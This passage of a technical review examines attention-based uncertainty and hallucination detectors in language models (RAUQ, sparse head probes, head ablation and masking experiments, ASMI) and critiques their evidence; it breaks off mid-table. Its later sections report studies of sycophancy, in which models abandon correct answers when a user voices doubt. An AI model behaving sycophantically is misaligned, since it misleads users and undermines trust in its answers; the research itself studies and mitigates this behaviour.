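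RAUQ tends to pick the same heads each time. In layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B, it picked head 28 for every answer in both a translation dataset and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The most frequent choice was the same on both datasets in 11 of the 13 layers. Vazhentsev and colleagues take this consistency as support for their view that certain heads are particularly sensitive to hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). But RAUQ picks heads by how much they attend to the preceding token, without using information about which answers are right, so the consistency shows only that the same heads usually attend most to that token.

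### What the attention term adds

The researchers tested RAUQ on nine models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters. Of the twelve datasets, seven were for question answering, three for summarisation and two for translation. Their main metric was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a user discards the most uncertain ones, up to half of them. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding in the best possible order scores 1.

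Across the four main base models, which have 7 to 10 billion parameters, RAUQ had an average PRR of 0.384, followed by perplexity with 0.357. By AUROC, the lead was 0.716 to 0.710. RAUQ beat methods that sample several answers by a wider margin, and it was much faster. On Llama 3.1 8B it took 1.17 seconds per answer, compared with 1.16 for generating the answer alone and 6.40 for semantic entropy.

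These results show that RAUQ is a good detector for its cost, but not how much of its success comes from attention. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper compares several versions of the score, with these averages over the twelve datasets:

| What the score uses | PRR |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.413 |
| Token probability and attention, without the previous token's confidence | 0.388 |
| Token probabilities alone (perplexity) | 0.370 |
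| Full formula without the attention weight | 0.330 |
| Attention weights of the selected heads alone | 0.144 |

The full formula beats plain perplexity by 0.043, which is a fairer measure of what attention contributes than the 0.083 drop in performance from leaving out the attention weight. Without attention, the formula puts 80 per cent of the weight on the confidence of earlier tokens and does worse than plain perplexity.

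About half of that gain comes from one science question dataset, SciQ, where RAUQ scores 0.506 and perplexity only 0.244. The probability of the whole answer, which multiplies the token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms, scores 0.459 there without using attention. Like RAUQ, it makes long answers look less certain. The attention term may therefore help on SciQ mainly by penalising length. Replacing the attention weight with a constant such as 0.5 would check this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. On TruthfulQA, where the researchers first examined the pattern, RAUQ scores slightly lower than perplexity (0.364 versus 0.377).

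Another comparison tests whether the useful information is a sudden drop in attention, as at "falcon". The researchers replaced the attention weight with its ratio to the head's average weight so far in the answer, which lowered the PRR from 0.413 to 0.289. Subtracting the average instead gave 0.361. These results don't support the idea that RAUQ works by detecting drops. They don't rule out drops as a signal, though, because the ratio is close to 1 most of the time and the formula then behaves much like the version without attention.

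The researchers also replaced the attention weights with scores from a gradient-based method that estimates how much each part of the output projection contributes. The average PRR on seven datasets fell only slightly, from 0.444 to 0.440. They present this as a sign that RAUQ could work for models without standard attention. It also suggests that the gain doesn't depend on attention weights specifically.

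### The criticism of RAUQ's attention term

For instruction-tuned models, RAUQ uses a different measure of the model's confidence in each token. In place of the probability $p_i$, it takes

$$s_i = \log |V| - H_i,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H_i$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution. It also sets $\alpha$ to 0.9. On two instruction-tuned models, this version averaged 0.379, compared with 0.365 for the plain average of the token entropies.

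Attention has very little influence in this version. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, $\log |V|$ is 11.8, so a fairly confident model might have $s_i = 11$ for two tokens in a row. If the attention weight between them falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the second token's confidence falls from 10.45 to 10.01. This changes the token's contribution to the uncertainty score by 0.04, compared with 0.56 for the same fall in the three-token example.

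Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, tested both versions of RAUQ as rivals to a method of their own. They conclude that RAUQ's competitiveness comes from its entropy term "rather than from attention". Their evidence is that the entropy version did better than the probability version on CoQA in all four of their base models. But both versions include attention, so the gap between them says little about what attention adds. It is more informative to compare the entropy version with token entropy alone. Averaged over the four models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, their PRR results are:

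| Dataset | Probability of the whole answer | Average token entropy | RAUQ with probability | RAUQ with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| BabiQA (short artificial stories) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

RAUQ with entropy beats plain token entropy for every model on CoQA and SQuAD, but loses for every model on BabiQA, the dataset with the largest sampling errors. The two hardly differ on TriviaQA. So the attention term, together with the running score it belongs to, improves on entropy alone for some tasks. Kim and colleagues are right that most of RAUQ's performance comes from the model's output probabilities, but their results don't show that attention contributes nothing.

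*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) also compared RAUQ with other scores on Qwen2.5 7B. On summarisation, measures based only on token probabilities did best, as perplexity had in the original tests of that model. RAUQ's advantage therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

Even where RAUQ is useful, it misses many confident errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TruthfulQA by hand. Of the 20 answers with the highest uncertainty scores, 19 were wrong, but so were 10 of the 20 with the lowest. Most of those confident errors repeated common misconceptions.

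### How far attention is from uniform

Van Dijk's method leaves out token probabilities altogether. It measures how far each head's attention weights are from a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the text the same weight. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. For weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$ over $T$ tokens, the uniform weight is $1/T$, so

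$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j \log \frac{a_j}{1/T} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j \log a_j + \log T \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j = \log T - H(a).$$

The last step holds because the weights add up to one, and $H(a)$ is their entropy. The formula has the same form as $s_i$ in RAUQ's entropy version, but it uses attention weights over the text instead of next-token probabilities.

With four tokens and equal weights, the divergence is 0. If all the weight goes to one token, it is log 4, or 1.39. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45. Moving the 0.7 from the last token to the first leaves the divergence at 0.45, because it depends on the sizes of the weights, not their positions. But if the last token is the one immediately before the current token, its weight has fallen from 0.7 to 0.1, which is the kind of change RAUQ detects. The two studies therefore measure different properties of attention, which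 may explain part of their disagreement.

Divergence also depends on text length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3, in a text of 100 tokens, and log 20, or 3.0, in a text of 200. Van Dijk checked whether answer length alone could predict correctness and found an AUROC of 0.36, which he treats as a weak reverse correlation. Reversing the score, so that shorter answers rank higher, gives 0.64. Length alone can't account for the probe's much better results, but it may contribute to them.

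For each answer, van Dijk averages a head's divergence over the answer's tokens. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, has 672 heads and so yields 672 numbers per answer. He trained a logistic probe on them by minimising

$$-\sum_{n} \big[y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\big] + \lambda \sum_{h} |w_h|,$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p_n$ is the probe's prediction and $w_h$ is its weight for head $h$. The penalty at the end sets many of the weights to exactly zero. What remains is a sparse probe, which uses only some of the heads.

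The probe predicted correctness fairly well in three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Its AUROC was around 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.89 to 0.91 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On school mathematics it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. The TruthfulQA results come from only 272 questions per run, fewer than the number of heads in the smallest model.

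*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) describes a similar probe that uses the negative logarithm of the sum of a head's squared attention weights instead of the usual entropy. This is the logarithm of the effective number of tokens the head attends to, calculated in the same way as the effective number of heads.

### Deleting heads from the probe

To see whether a few heads carried the signal, van Dijk ranked them by the size of their weights in the probe and deleted the top ones from its inputs. He also deleted the early, middle or late third of the layers. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, the results were:

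| Measurements deleted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| Top 5 heads | 0.857 |
| Top 10 heads | 0.853 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.862 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.872 |
| Early layers | 0.849 |
| Middle layers | 0.844 |
| Late layers | 0.862 |

No deletion lowered the AUROC by more than 0.014, so no small group of heads is essential to the probe. Deleting the top 50 even raised the AUROC slightly, though those heads may still have been useful. With 672 inputs and 2,000 questions, a probe can fit accidental patterns in its training data, so removing inputs can make it more accurate on new questions.

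The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret because the paper gives no margins of error for them. The starting value also varies for the same model and dataset, from 0.835 in the main results to 0.871 in another test of the probe on answer tokens. This 0.036 gap is larger than the effect of any deletion. The main results may also contain a mistake, because the figures for Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA are identical in all three metrics, including their margins of error.

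Van Dijk nevertheless concludes that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers, where deletion did the most damage. The middle third also contained 54 per cent of the heads that the probe selected in Llama and 46 per cent in Mistral. In Qwen3 4B it contained only 36 per cent, about what a random choice would give.

He also says that the signal is concentrated on names and numbers, but the evidence is weak. On TriviaQA, 73 per cent of the words in the top 1 per cent by divergence were named entities, compared with about 67 per cent of all words. The analysis covered 1,445 words, so the top 1 per cent contains only about 15.

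Two other tests help locate the signal in the text. A probe on the question's tokens alone reached an AUROC of 0.767, so part of the signal exists before the model starts to answer. As with other probes, this part may reflect how hard the question looks. When van Dijk used each head's highest divergence in an answer instead of its average, the AUROC fell to 0.795. The signal in his measure therefore seems to build up over many tokens rather than depend on a single moment like the one at "falcon".

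### How both studies can be right

RAUQ uses one head per layer, while van Dijk's probe performs just as well without its best heads. Both results are possible if many heads carry correlated copies of the same signal, because one head would then be enough to detect most of it and no particular head would be necessary.

If measurements from 50 heads each predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, and the noise in any two had a correlation of 0.5, their average would have an AUROC of 0.828. Removing ten heads would lower it only to 0.827, although each of the ten would be a decent detector by itself. Adding heads soon helps very little because much of the noise is common to all of them and doesn't average out.

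Correlation between heads would also explain why the sparse probe selects different heads on different datasets. Suppose two heads have identical measurements, and their weights in the probe must add up to 2. Each head can have a weight of 1, or one can have 2 and the other 0. Both options give the same predictions, and the penalty is also the same because 1 + 1 = 2 + 0. When the measurements are nearly identical, small random differences in the data determine which head the probe selects.

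In Van Dijk's list of selected heads, only three Llama heads appear for two datasets, and no head in any model appears for all four. For Llama on TriviaQA, the list contains only two heads that the probe selected repeatedly when he reshuffled the data. He takes the small overlap between datasets as evidence against a single universal uncertainty head. That seems right about the heads this probe selects, but a head missing from the list may carry as much of the signal as one on it.

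He also notes that the three models share no selected head, counting heads as the same if they have the same layer and number. This means very little, because heads in a layer have no natural order, and head 8 in one model need not correspond to head 8 in another. To compare models, he would have to match heads by their behaviour, as Bali and colleagues did.

RAUQ's results give some further support to the idea that heads in different layers carry copies of the same signal. On six datasets, using only the selected head from layer 22 gave an average PRR of 0.385, slightly better than the 0.380 from all 13 middle layers. Fixing one head per layer, chosen using labelled examples, also made almost no difference, giving 0.394 compared with 0.395 for the usual rule. Layer 30 was less useful. Its selected head gave 0.320, while perplexity averaged 0.315 on the same datasets, so attention in that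 layer added almost nothing overall. All of these scores also include the same token probabilities, so the layers may look more alike than their attention weights are.

Shelmanov and colleagues provide somewhat cleaner evidence. They trained a small separate transformer to detect false claims from the attention weights and token probabilities of Mistral 7B Instruct. When they varied which layer supplied the attention weights, individual middle layers gave fairly good results, and layers 14, 18 and 20 did best. This suggests that much of the information is available in each of several layers.

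None of these results proves that the heads hold copies of the same signal. Van Dijk could also delete ten heads with little loss if many heads each carried a weak, independent signal, as in the earlier example with 16 heads. Training a probe on each head separately would distinguish the two cases.

### Neither study ablates a head

The ablations in both papers leave the model itself unchanged. Vazhentsev and colleagues change the formula that combines attention weights and probabilities. Van Dijk removes input features from the probe and says explicitly that his work doesn't establish a causal relationship. Neither study therefore shows that any head produces uncertainty or causes errors.

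The timing of the falcon example also makes a causal reading doubtful. Vazhentsev and colleagues define the attention weight as going from the new token to the one before it. Taken literally, the model computes this weight only after it has chosen "falcon" and received it as input. The drop can't have caused that word, though it could affect the words that follow. (Elsewhere they describe the weight as part of generating the token, which would put it one step earlier.)

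*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) adds to the earlier evidence that a striking attention pattern may have no effect. It examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Two heads in its first layer concentrated their attention about equally, with entropies of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patching indicated that the predictions depended on one of these heads but not on the other's attention.

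A direct test of RAUQ's explanation would hold the attention weight of a selected head, such as head 28 in layer 13, at its usual level while the model writes a wrong answer. If the answer and its token probabilities stayed the same, the lower weight would be only a symptom of the error. If they changed, the test would still need the usual controls for general damage to the model and redundant copies of the signal.

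## Switching off named heads: made-up planets and abandoned answers

Two other experiments did switch off attention heads in a running model, and both identified particular heads as carrying uncertainty. One used questions about a planet that doesn't exist, and the other asked a model whether it was sure of an answer it had just got right.

### Water on Planet Xylon

In an exploratory forum post, a newcomer to the field compared how two small models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, process two questions: "What is the freezing point of water at standard atmospheric pressure?" and "What is the freezing point of water on Planet Xylon?" Small models tend to answer questions like the second confidently, and the experimenter wanted to know whether the models had detected that the planet was fictional.

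The experimenter measured uncertainty as the total probability a model gives to twelve words and fragments, including "unknown", "unsure", "impossible", "fictional", "made" and "up". The experimenter tracked this probability through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model stopped there. For the fictional planet, the probability jumped at layer 11 of Llama's 16 layers (numbered from 0) and then fell. In Qwen it had several peaks, the largest at layer 8 of 28.

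The experimenter then zero-ablated heads in the layers with the highest values. Removing a few of them lowered the measure, so those heads seemed to produce the signal. But the measure rose when the experimenter removed certain heads in layer 14, which suggested that these heads suppress uncertainty so that the model can give a confident answer.

The last step was activation patching. Copying the output of head 3 in layer 11 (L11H3) from the ordinary question into the run on the fictional planet lowered Llama's measure by about 14 per cent. Doing the same with L8H11 in Qwen lowered its measure by 7 per cent. Copying in the opposite direction raised the measure on the ordinary question. We would expect modest effects in both directions if each head carried a small share of the signal and most of it came from elsewhere.

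### What the word list picks up

A model that is about to decline to answer usually starts with a word that isn't on the list. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked small models questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and treated "I", "Unfortunately" and "There" as typical openings of a cautious reply. A model that was nearly certain to begin with "I'm sorry" would score close to zero on the forum post's measure. The listed words "made" and "up" also appear in many sentences that have nothing to do with doubt, and a high probability for "fictional" could mean that the model is quite sure the planet is invented.

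The fall after layer 11 can happen without any head suppressing the listed words. Suppose those words have a total probability of 1 per cent at layer 11 and the word "The" has 10 per cent. If later layers raise the logit of "The" by 5 and change no other logits, the listed words drop to 0.06 per cent because "The" has become by far the most likely first word of the answer.

The ablation effects were also tiny. For comparison, the experimenter ablated two heads in layer 4 that had not stood out in the earlier steps, and the measure rose by 0.000009 and 0.000016. If the model spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token would get 0.000008, so slight general damage to the prediction could produce a rise of this size. Since ablating heads with no suspected role also raised the measure, a rise after ablating heads in layer 14 is weak evidence that those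 heads are suppressors.

The 14 per cent drop from patching is relative. If the listed words had a total probability of 0.001, the patch would lower it to 0.00086 and the answer would almost certainly stay the same. The patch also carried over more than the difference between real and fictional, because one question is about standard pressure and the other about a planet. The experimenter got similar results from other prompts, but the set was small, and the post gives no comparison with random heads from the same layer.

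It is also unclear whether these models generally detect invented names without showing it in their answers. When Galeone and colleagues asked the same two instruction-tuned models about invented places, Llama always declined to answer and Qwen declined 40 per cent of the time. These results may differ from those for planets because of the questions. Water has a familiar freezing point, so a model can treat Planet Xylon as hypothetical and reply "0 °C", but a question about the capital of Norlandia has no such default answer.

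### Rare names and unknown ones

The experimenter also plotted the attention weights of L11H3. On the ordinary question, tokens attended mainly to themselves, while on the fictional question, more of the weight went to the made-up words. The experimenter therefore describes the head as a detector of rare or out-of-distribution tokens. If so, the head may not track uncertainty at all, because a model can confidently answer "Which letter does Xylon start with?" even though "Xylon" is just as rare there.

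Spelling alone often helps distinguish real names from fabricated ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier using only short runs of letters did this with an AUROC of 0.786. In Gemma 2 2B Instruct, a small model from Google, Galeone and colleagues could do so with 83 per cent accuracy from the length of the name's vector before the first layer had computed anything. They also found a head, L9H2, whose output separated invented places from real ones perfectly, and obscure real places from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. They take the second result as evidence that the head does not rely on a superficial cue, but obscure places also have rarer names.

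Better evidence that models recognise names, and don't just react to odd spelling, comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, the source of the recognition directions mentioned earlier. These directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a residual stream vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

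Here $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the activations $a_j$ are zero for any token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature. The researchers prompted Gemma 2 for facts about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. To find a known-entity feature for each model, they scored every feature on each of the four types of name by subtracting how often it was active on unknown names from how often it was active on known ones. They picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They found an unknown-entity feature for each model in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

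The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the player "Wilson Brown", although both names are common, and on "20 Angry Men", which differs from a famous film title by one number. A detector of rare tokens would probably miss both. On songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active 53 per cent of the time and the known-entity feature 6 per cent.

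The researchers also tested a related explanation, that the features track how predictable a token is from the preceding text. Over ordinary web text, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity one, which they call negligible. But the known-entity feature is active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens. An on/off feature that rare would have a correlation of only about 0.08 even if the tokens it marked were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The known-entity result is therefore weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks, and examples like "Wilson Brown" are more convincing.

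### Strong steering and weak natural effects

To see whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added a large multiple of the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which then declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. When asked "Are you sure you know" the name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the known-entity feature only slightly strengthened that preference. So a feature can strongly affect whether the model declines to answer but have little effect on its answers about whether it knows a name.

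The steering pushed the features far beyond their normal values. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on 400 questions and confirmed that such steering raises abstention, from 33 to 79 per cent. They then set the unknown-entity feature to a high but natural value at the last token of the name. This changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Even the extreme value from the original steering raised abstention by only 12 points when they applied it at that token alone.

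They also copied natural values between matched questions about known and unknown names, from known to unknown and the reverse. For comparison, they did the same with a direction through the average states for known and unknown names. The table shows how much of the natural difference in abstention each operation moved. That difference was 27.7 percentage points in Gemma and 44.8 in Llama.

| What Che and Li copied | Model | Share gained by known-name questions | Share lost by unknown-name questions |
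|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 5% | 20% |
| Average direction | Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 27% | 61% |
| Average direction | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results is clearly different from zero. The average directions have much larger effects, and each model matches a different one of the four possibilities described earlier. In Llama, copying the signal in nearly reproduces the behaviour but removing it changes little, as would happen with redundant copies. Self-repair could also explain the small effect of removal. In Gemma, removing the signal does considerable damage, but copying it in is not enough to reproduce the behaviour, as would happen with an interaction.

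Che and Li also asked the model about the same thing under a common and a rare name, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The common name raised the known-entity feature and increased the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of that accuracy gain, while copying only the feature's value recovered none. The residual stream vector at the name therefore contains what the model needs, but this feature is only a small part of it.

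These features belong to the residual stream, so they don't show which heads or MLP blocks produce the signal. Galeone and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B Instruct, MLP blocks contributed 5.66 times as much as attention along their chosen direction. But they built that direction from words that open cautious and confident replies, so the ratio describes how the model prepares its first word more than how it recognises a place. L9H2 could still be a perfect detector, because a probe on one head can work well even if the head adds little to the residual stream.

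They also zeroed all attention in the last nine layers. The model then declined 75 per cent of questions about invented places, up from 60 per cent, while its accuracy on real places fell only from 100 to 95 per cent. This mildly supports the forum post's idea that later heads make the model less likely to admit ignorance, at least in Gemma. But they probably used only 20 questions of each kind, in which case the rise amounts to three questions.

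### Asking a model whether it is sure

Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, looked for heads that make a model abandon a correct answer. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a question that the sentence answers. After a correct reply, they asked the model whether it was sure and told it to respond only with "yes" or "no". They used the share of "no" responses to measure what they call unwanted uncertainty.

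In runs where the model wrongly said "no", they recorded which heads gave their strongest attention to the word "yes" or "no", and ranked these heads by how often they did so. They used 27 hidden sentences to find the heads, then switched off (masked) the highest-ranked ones in 400 prompts built around five new sentences.

| Heads masked | Model stands by its correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
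| Top 5 that attend to "yes" or "no" when the model gives way | 82.5% |
| Top 10 | 78.0% |
| Top 15 | 72.8% |
| Top 20 | 54.0% |
| 10 that attend to "no" only when the model gives way | 68.8% |
| Head 23 of layer 11 | 69.0% |
| Head 23 of layer 11 and head 25 of layer 17 | 72.3% |

Masking five of the model's 1,024 heads changed 60 of the 400 responses, a large effect for so few heads. But the selection rule would also pick up heads that attend to the two permitted responses regardless of which one the model chooses. The sixth row is a better test because it excludes heads that also attend to "no" when the model keeps its answer. Masking ten of the remaining heads changed only about five responses.

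Attention measurements can also miss heads that matter. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth), reports that only ablation identified its most sycophancy-specific head, L30H7.

The gain from masking the first five heads shrank as Singha Roy and colleagues masked more. The later heads may help the model keep its answer, or the damage from masking may have built up. The score of 54 per cent with 20 heads masked is close to the score expected from choosing "yes" or "no" at random.

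The paper reports no results for random sets of five heads. Its only random comparison is in an earlier experiment, which tested whether retrieval heads (heads that copy passages from earlier text into an answer) keep the model steady. Singha Roy and colleagues masked 10 to 50 of the top-ranked retrieval heads and, separately, the same number of random heads. Up to 30 heads, both kinds of masking reduced the share of "yes" at a similar rate, so retrieval heads had no special role. This also suggests that masking random heads tends to lower the share of "yes", so general damage is a less likely explanation for the rise to 82.5 per cent.

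But that experiment used a different hidden sentence, and the model kept its answer in 78.8 per cent of cases before any masking, compared with 67.5 per cent in the table. Changing the sentences therefore moved the result by 11 points, nearly as much as masking the five heads. If the five test sentences were used equally often, each appeared in 80 prompts, so one sentence could account for all 60 changed responses. The gain from head 23 of layer 11 alone was only six responses. A useful control would mask many random sets of five heads from the same layers on the same prompts.

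The results also give little evidence about whether heads in the same layer share a signal, because the two heads the paper names are six layers apart. They don't show whether those two heads work independently, either. Masking the first raised the share of "yes" answers by 1.5 percentage points, and masking both raised it by 4.8. If masking only the second raised it by 3.3 points, the effects would be additive, but the table doesn't include that measurement.

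### The control in which "no" is correct

Masking these heads might just make the model say "yes" more often. To check, Singha Roy and colleagues put wrong answers into the conversation, so that the right response to the follow-up question was "no". The model said "no" every time, before and after masking.

This rules out a strong bias towards "yes" but not a moderate one. Suppose masking raises the logit of "yes" by 1 relative to "no". A "no" with a probability of 0.60 would drop to 0.36, changing the response, but one with a probability of 0.99 would drop only to 0.97, leaving the response the same. A moderate bias could restore correct answers that the model was unsure of while leaving the control at 100 per cent. Recording the probability of "no" would show whether masking had lowered it.

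Tests on five other datasets do suggest some bias. Masking barely changed the accuracy of the model's first answers, but the model said "yes" to the follow-up question slightly more often even when its first answer was wrong. When its first answer was correct, it said "yes" more often on the easier datasets but less often on mathematics problems. If the heads carried a signal of whether the answer is right, removing them might well make the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but an improvement would be harder to explain.

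### Whether giving way is uncertainty

In the hidden-sentence experiment, the correct answer is in the model's input, so the model should have little reason to be unsure. But some of the sentences were subjective or unverifiable, and the model abandoned these answers more often than factual ones. It is reasonable to be unsure of an opinion even after finding it in the text, so some responses counted as failures may reflect a sensible reading of the question.

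Other researchers treat abandoning an answer when challenged as sycophancy. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) responded to models' correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 2 13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake 99.92 per cent of the time, so its admissions can't indicate which answers it was unsure of.

To find the heads responsible, Chen, Huang and colleagues used path patching with two versions of the challenge, one where the user disagrees and one where the user agrees. About 4 per cent of heads had a noticeable effect. The strongest, head 35 of layer 31, changed the model's relative preference for apologising by 5.1 per cent. As they mean-ablated the top heads one after another, the apology rate fell from 100 to 18 per cent. This is much stronger evidence of localisation than the planet experiment, but it localises a reaction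 to the user's opinion.

The researchers did not repeat the ablation with random heads, but they did compare retraining 64 selected heads with retraining random sets of 64. The retraining was meant to make the model resist unfounded challenges. It raised the rate at which the model refused to apologise for a correct answer from nearly zero to 72 per cent with the selected heads and 60 per cent with random ones. Because random heads gave most of the benefit, the success of the retraining is weak evidence that the selected heads are special.

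*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that a head that carries the user's opinion may also have other functions. Masking the head removes those too. The five heads that Singha Roy and colleagues masked might therefore matter because they process the permitted responses or help the model follow the instruction to choose one.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, give another reason to distinguish giving in to a user from being uncertain. They trained probes to predict whether Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B would abandon a correct answer when the user expressed doubt. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried a strong signal, and these attended heavily to the user's words of doubt. Shifting these heads' outputs along the probes' directions reduced the share of correct answers that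 Llama abandoned from 52 to 25 per cent, and Gemma's from 41 to 34 per cent. Shifting the outputs of Gemma's heads in random directions barely changed its accuracy after the user's challenge. The probes' directions overlapped little with those earlier work had linked to truthfulness, so resisting pressure and tracking the truth seem to depend on partly different signals.

Uncertainty could still influence which answers a model abandons. Singha Roy and colleagues could test this by recording the probability of each answer before asking the follow-up question. If the five heads carry uncertainty, masking them should mainly keep the model from abandoning low-probability answers, but if they respond to being questioned, masking them should preserve high-probability answers just as often.

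## Masking heads at random within one layer

Unlike the experiments with named heads, the method used by Kim and colleagues, the critics of RAUQ (the attention-based detector by Vazhentsev and colleagues), doesn't start with a guess about which heads matter. ASMI (attention-subnetwork mutual information) switches off a small random set of one layer's 32 heads, repeats this with 40 different sets and measures how much the resulting predictions disagree. If they disagree a lot, the answer counts as uncertain, however confident the intact model was.

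The uncertainty signal here is how much the model's output changes when heads are masked at random. A researcher computes it by comparing 40 runs, so it need not exist as a direction or a value anywhere in a run without masking.

### Disagreement among masked runs

The model first writes its answer as usual, choosing the most probable token at each step. It then processes that answer 40 more times. In each pass, every head in the chosen layer has a 15 per cent chance of having its output set to zero just before the output projection, so a pass masks 4.8 heads on average. Each pass produces next-token probabilities at every position of the original answer rather than a new answer.

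Kim and colleagues chose 40 passes so that the chance of some head never being masked is below 5 per cent. They chose a masking rate of 15 per cent so that at least 95 per cent of passes lose no more than eight heads, a quarter of the layer. Earlier pruning studies had suggested that models tolerate losses of that size. With larger losses, the experiment would mostly measure general damage.

They tested four base models: Qwen3 4B and 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They mask heads in a layer about 60 per cent of the way up the stack, so in Qwen3 4B they compute the first 22 layers once and repeat only the last 14. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, this model took 4.14 seconds to write an answer and 6.35 seconds to write and score it with ASMI. Semantic entropy took 8.73 seconds.

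For one token of the answer, let $p^{(s)}$ be the predicted distribution in pass $s$ and $\bar p$ the average over all $S$ passes. The disagreement is

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p^{(s)}\big),$$

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The formula comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, who wanted to choose which examples a person should label next. It equals the mutual information between the unknown label and the model's parameters, meaning how much the label would tell us about which parameters are right. Both terms matter. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, the result is high only when the average prediction is uncertain and each setting of the parameters is nevertheless confident, which means that the settings disagree. ASMI uses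 random masks in place of different settings.

With two possible answers, "garden" and "bedroom", a model might give "garden" a probability of 0.9 under one mask and "bedroom" 0.9 under another. The average prediction is then 0.5 for each answer, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the model instead gives each answer 0.5 under both masks, the average prediction is the same, but the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0. The entropy of the average prediction can't distinguish these cases. Houlsby and colleagues make the same point about labelling, where a method that uses only this entropy keeps selecting inherently noisy examples, for which another label adds little information.

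In Bayesian statistics, disagreement of this kind indicates ignorance that more data could remove. Some researchers interpret disagreement under random masking the same way, but Kim and colleagues note formal objections and treat the number only as a measure of disagreement.

The main version of ASMI also multiplies each token's disagreement by $1 - A$, where $A$ measures how similar the competing tokens are in meaning. The score is therefore low when those tokens mean the same thing. On CoQA, this weighting improved the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), also used in the comparison with RAUQ, by 0.04 to 0.06.

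Averaging over masks adds almost nothing by itself. In Qwen3 4B, the entropy of the average prediction ranked answers almost exactly as the ordinary entropy did, with rank correlations of 0.97 or higher. Weighted disagreement clearly beat that entropy on both passage datasets in this test, by 0.046 on BabiQA and 0.093 on CoQA, but unweighted disagreement did not clearly beat it on either. The head-level results below use the unweighted form.

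### Answers from a passage and answers from memory

Kim and colleagues expected ASMI to work when the model takes its answer from a supplied text. A BabiQA question, for example, gives a few sentences about where people have gone and then asks where one of them is. The model can answer correctly only if its attention heads move the right location from the text to the end of the prompt. If they do this unreliably, masking a few of them should change the answer.

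TriviaQA supplies no passage, so the model must recall the fact. On the usual account, facts are stored mainly in MLP blocks, and attention heads only extract them. The heads extract a fact whether it is stored strongly or weakly, so masking them should reveal little about whether the answer is right.

The table gives the PRR of weighted ASMI first and then that of the whole answer's probability, which costs nothing extra to compute.

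| Dataset | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
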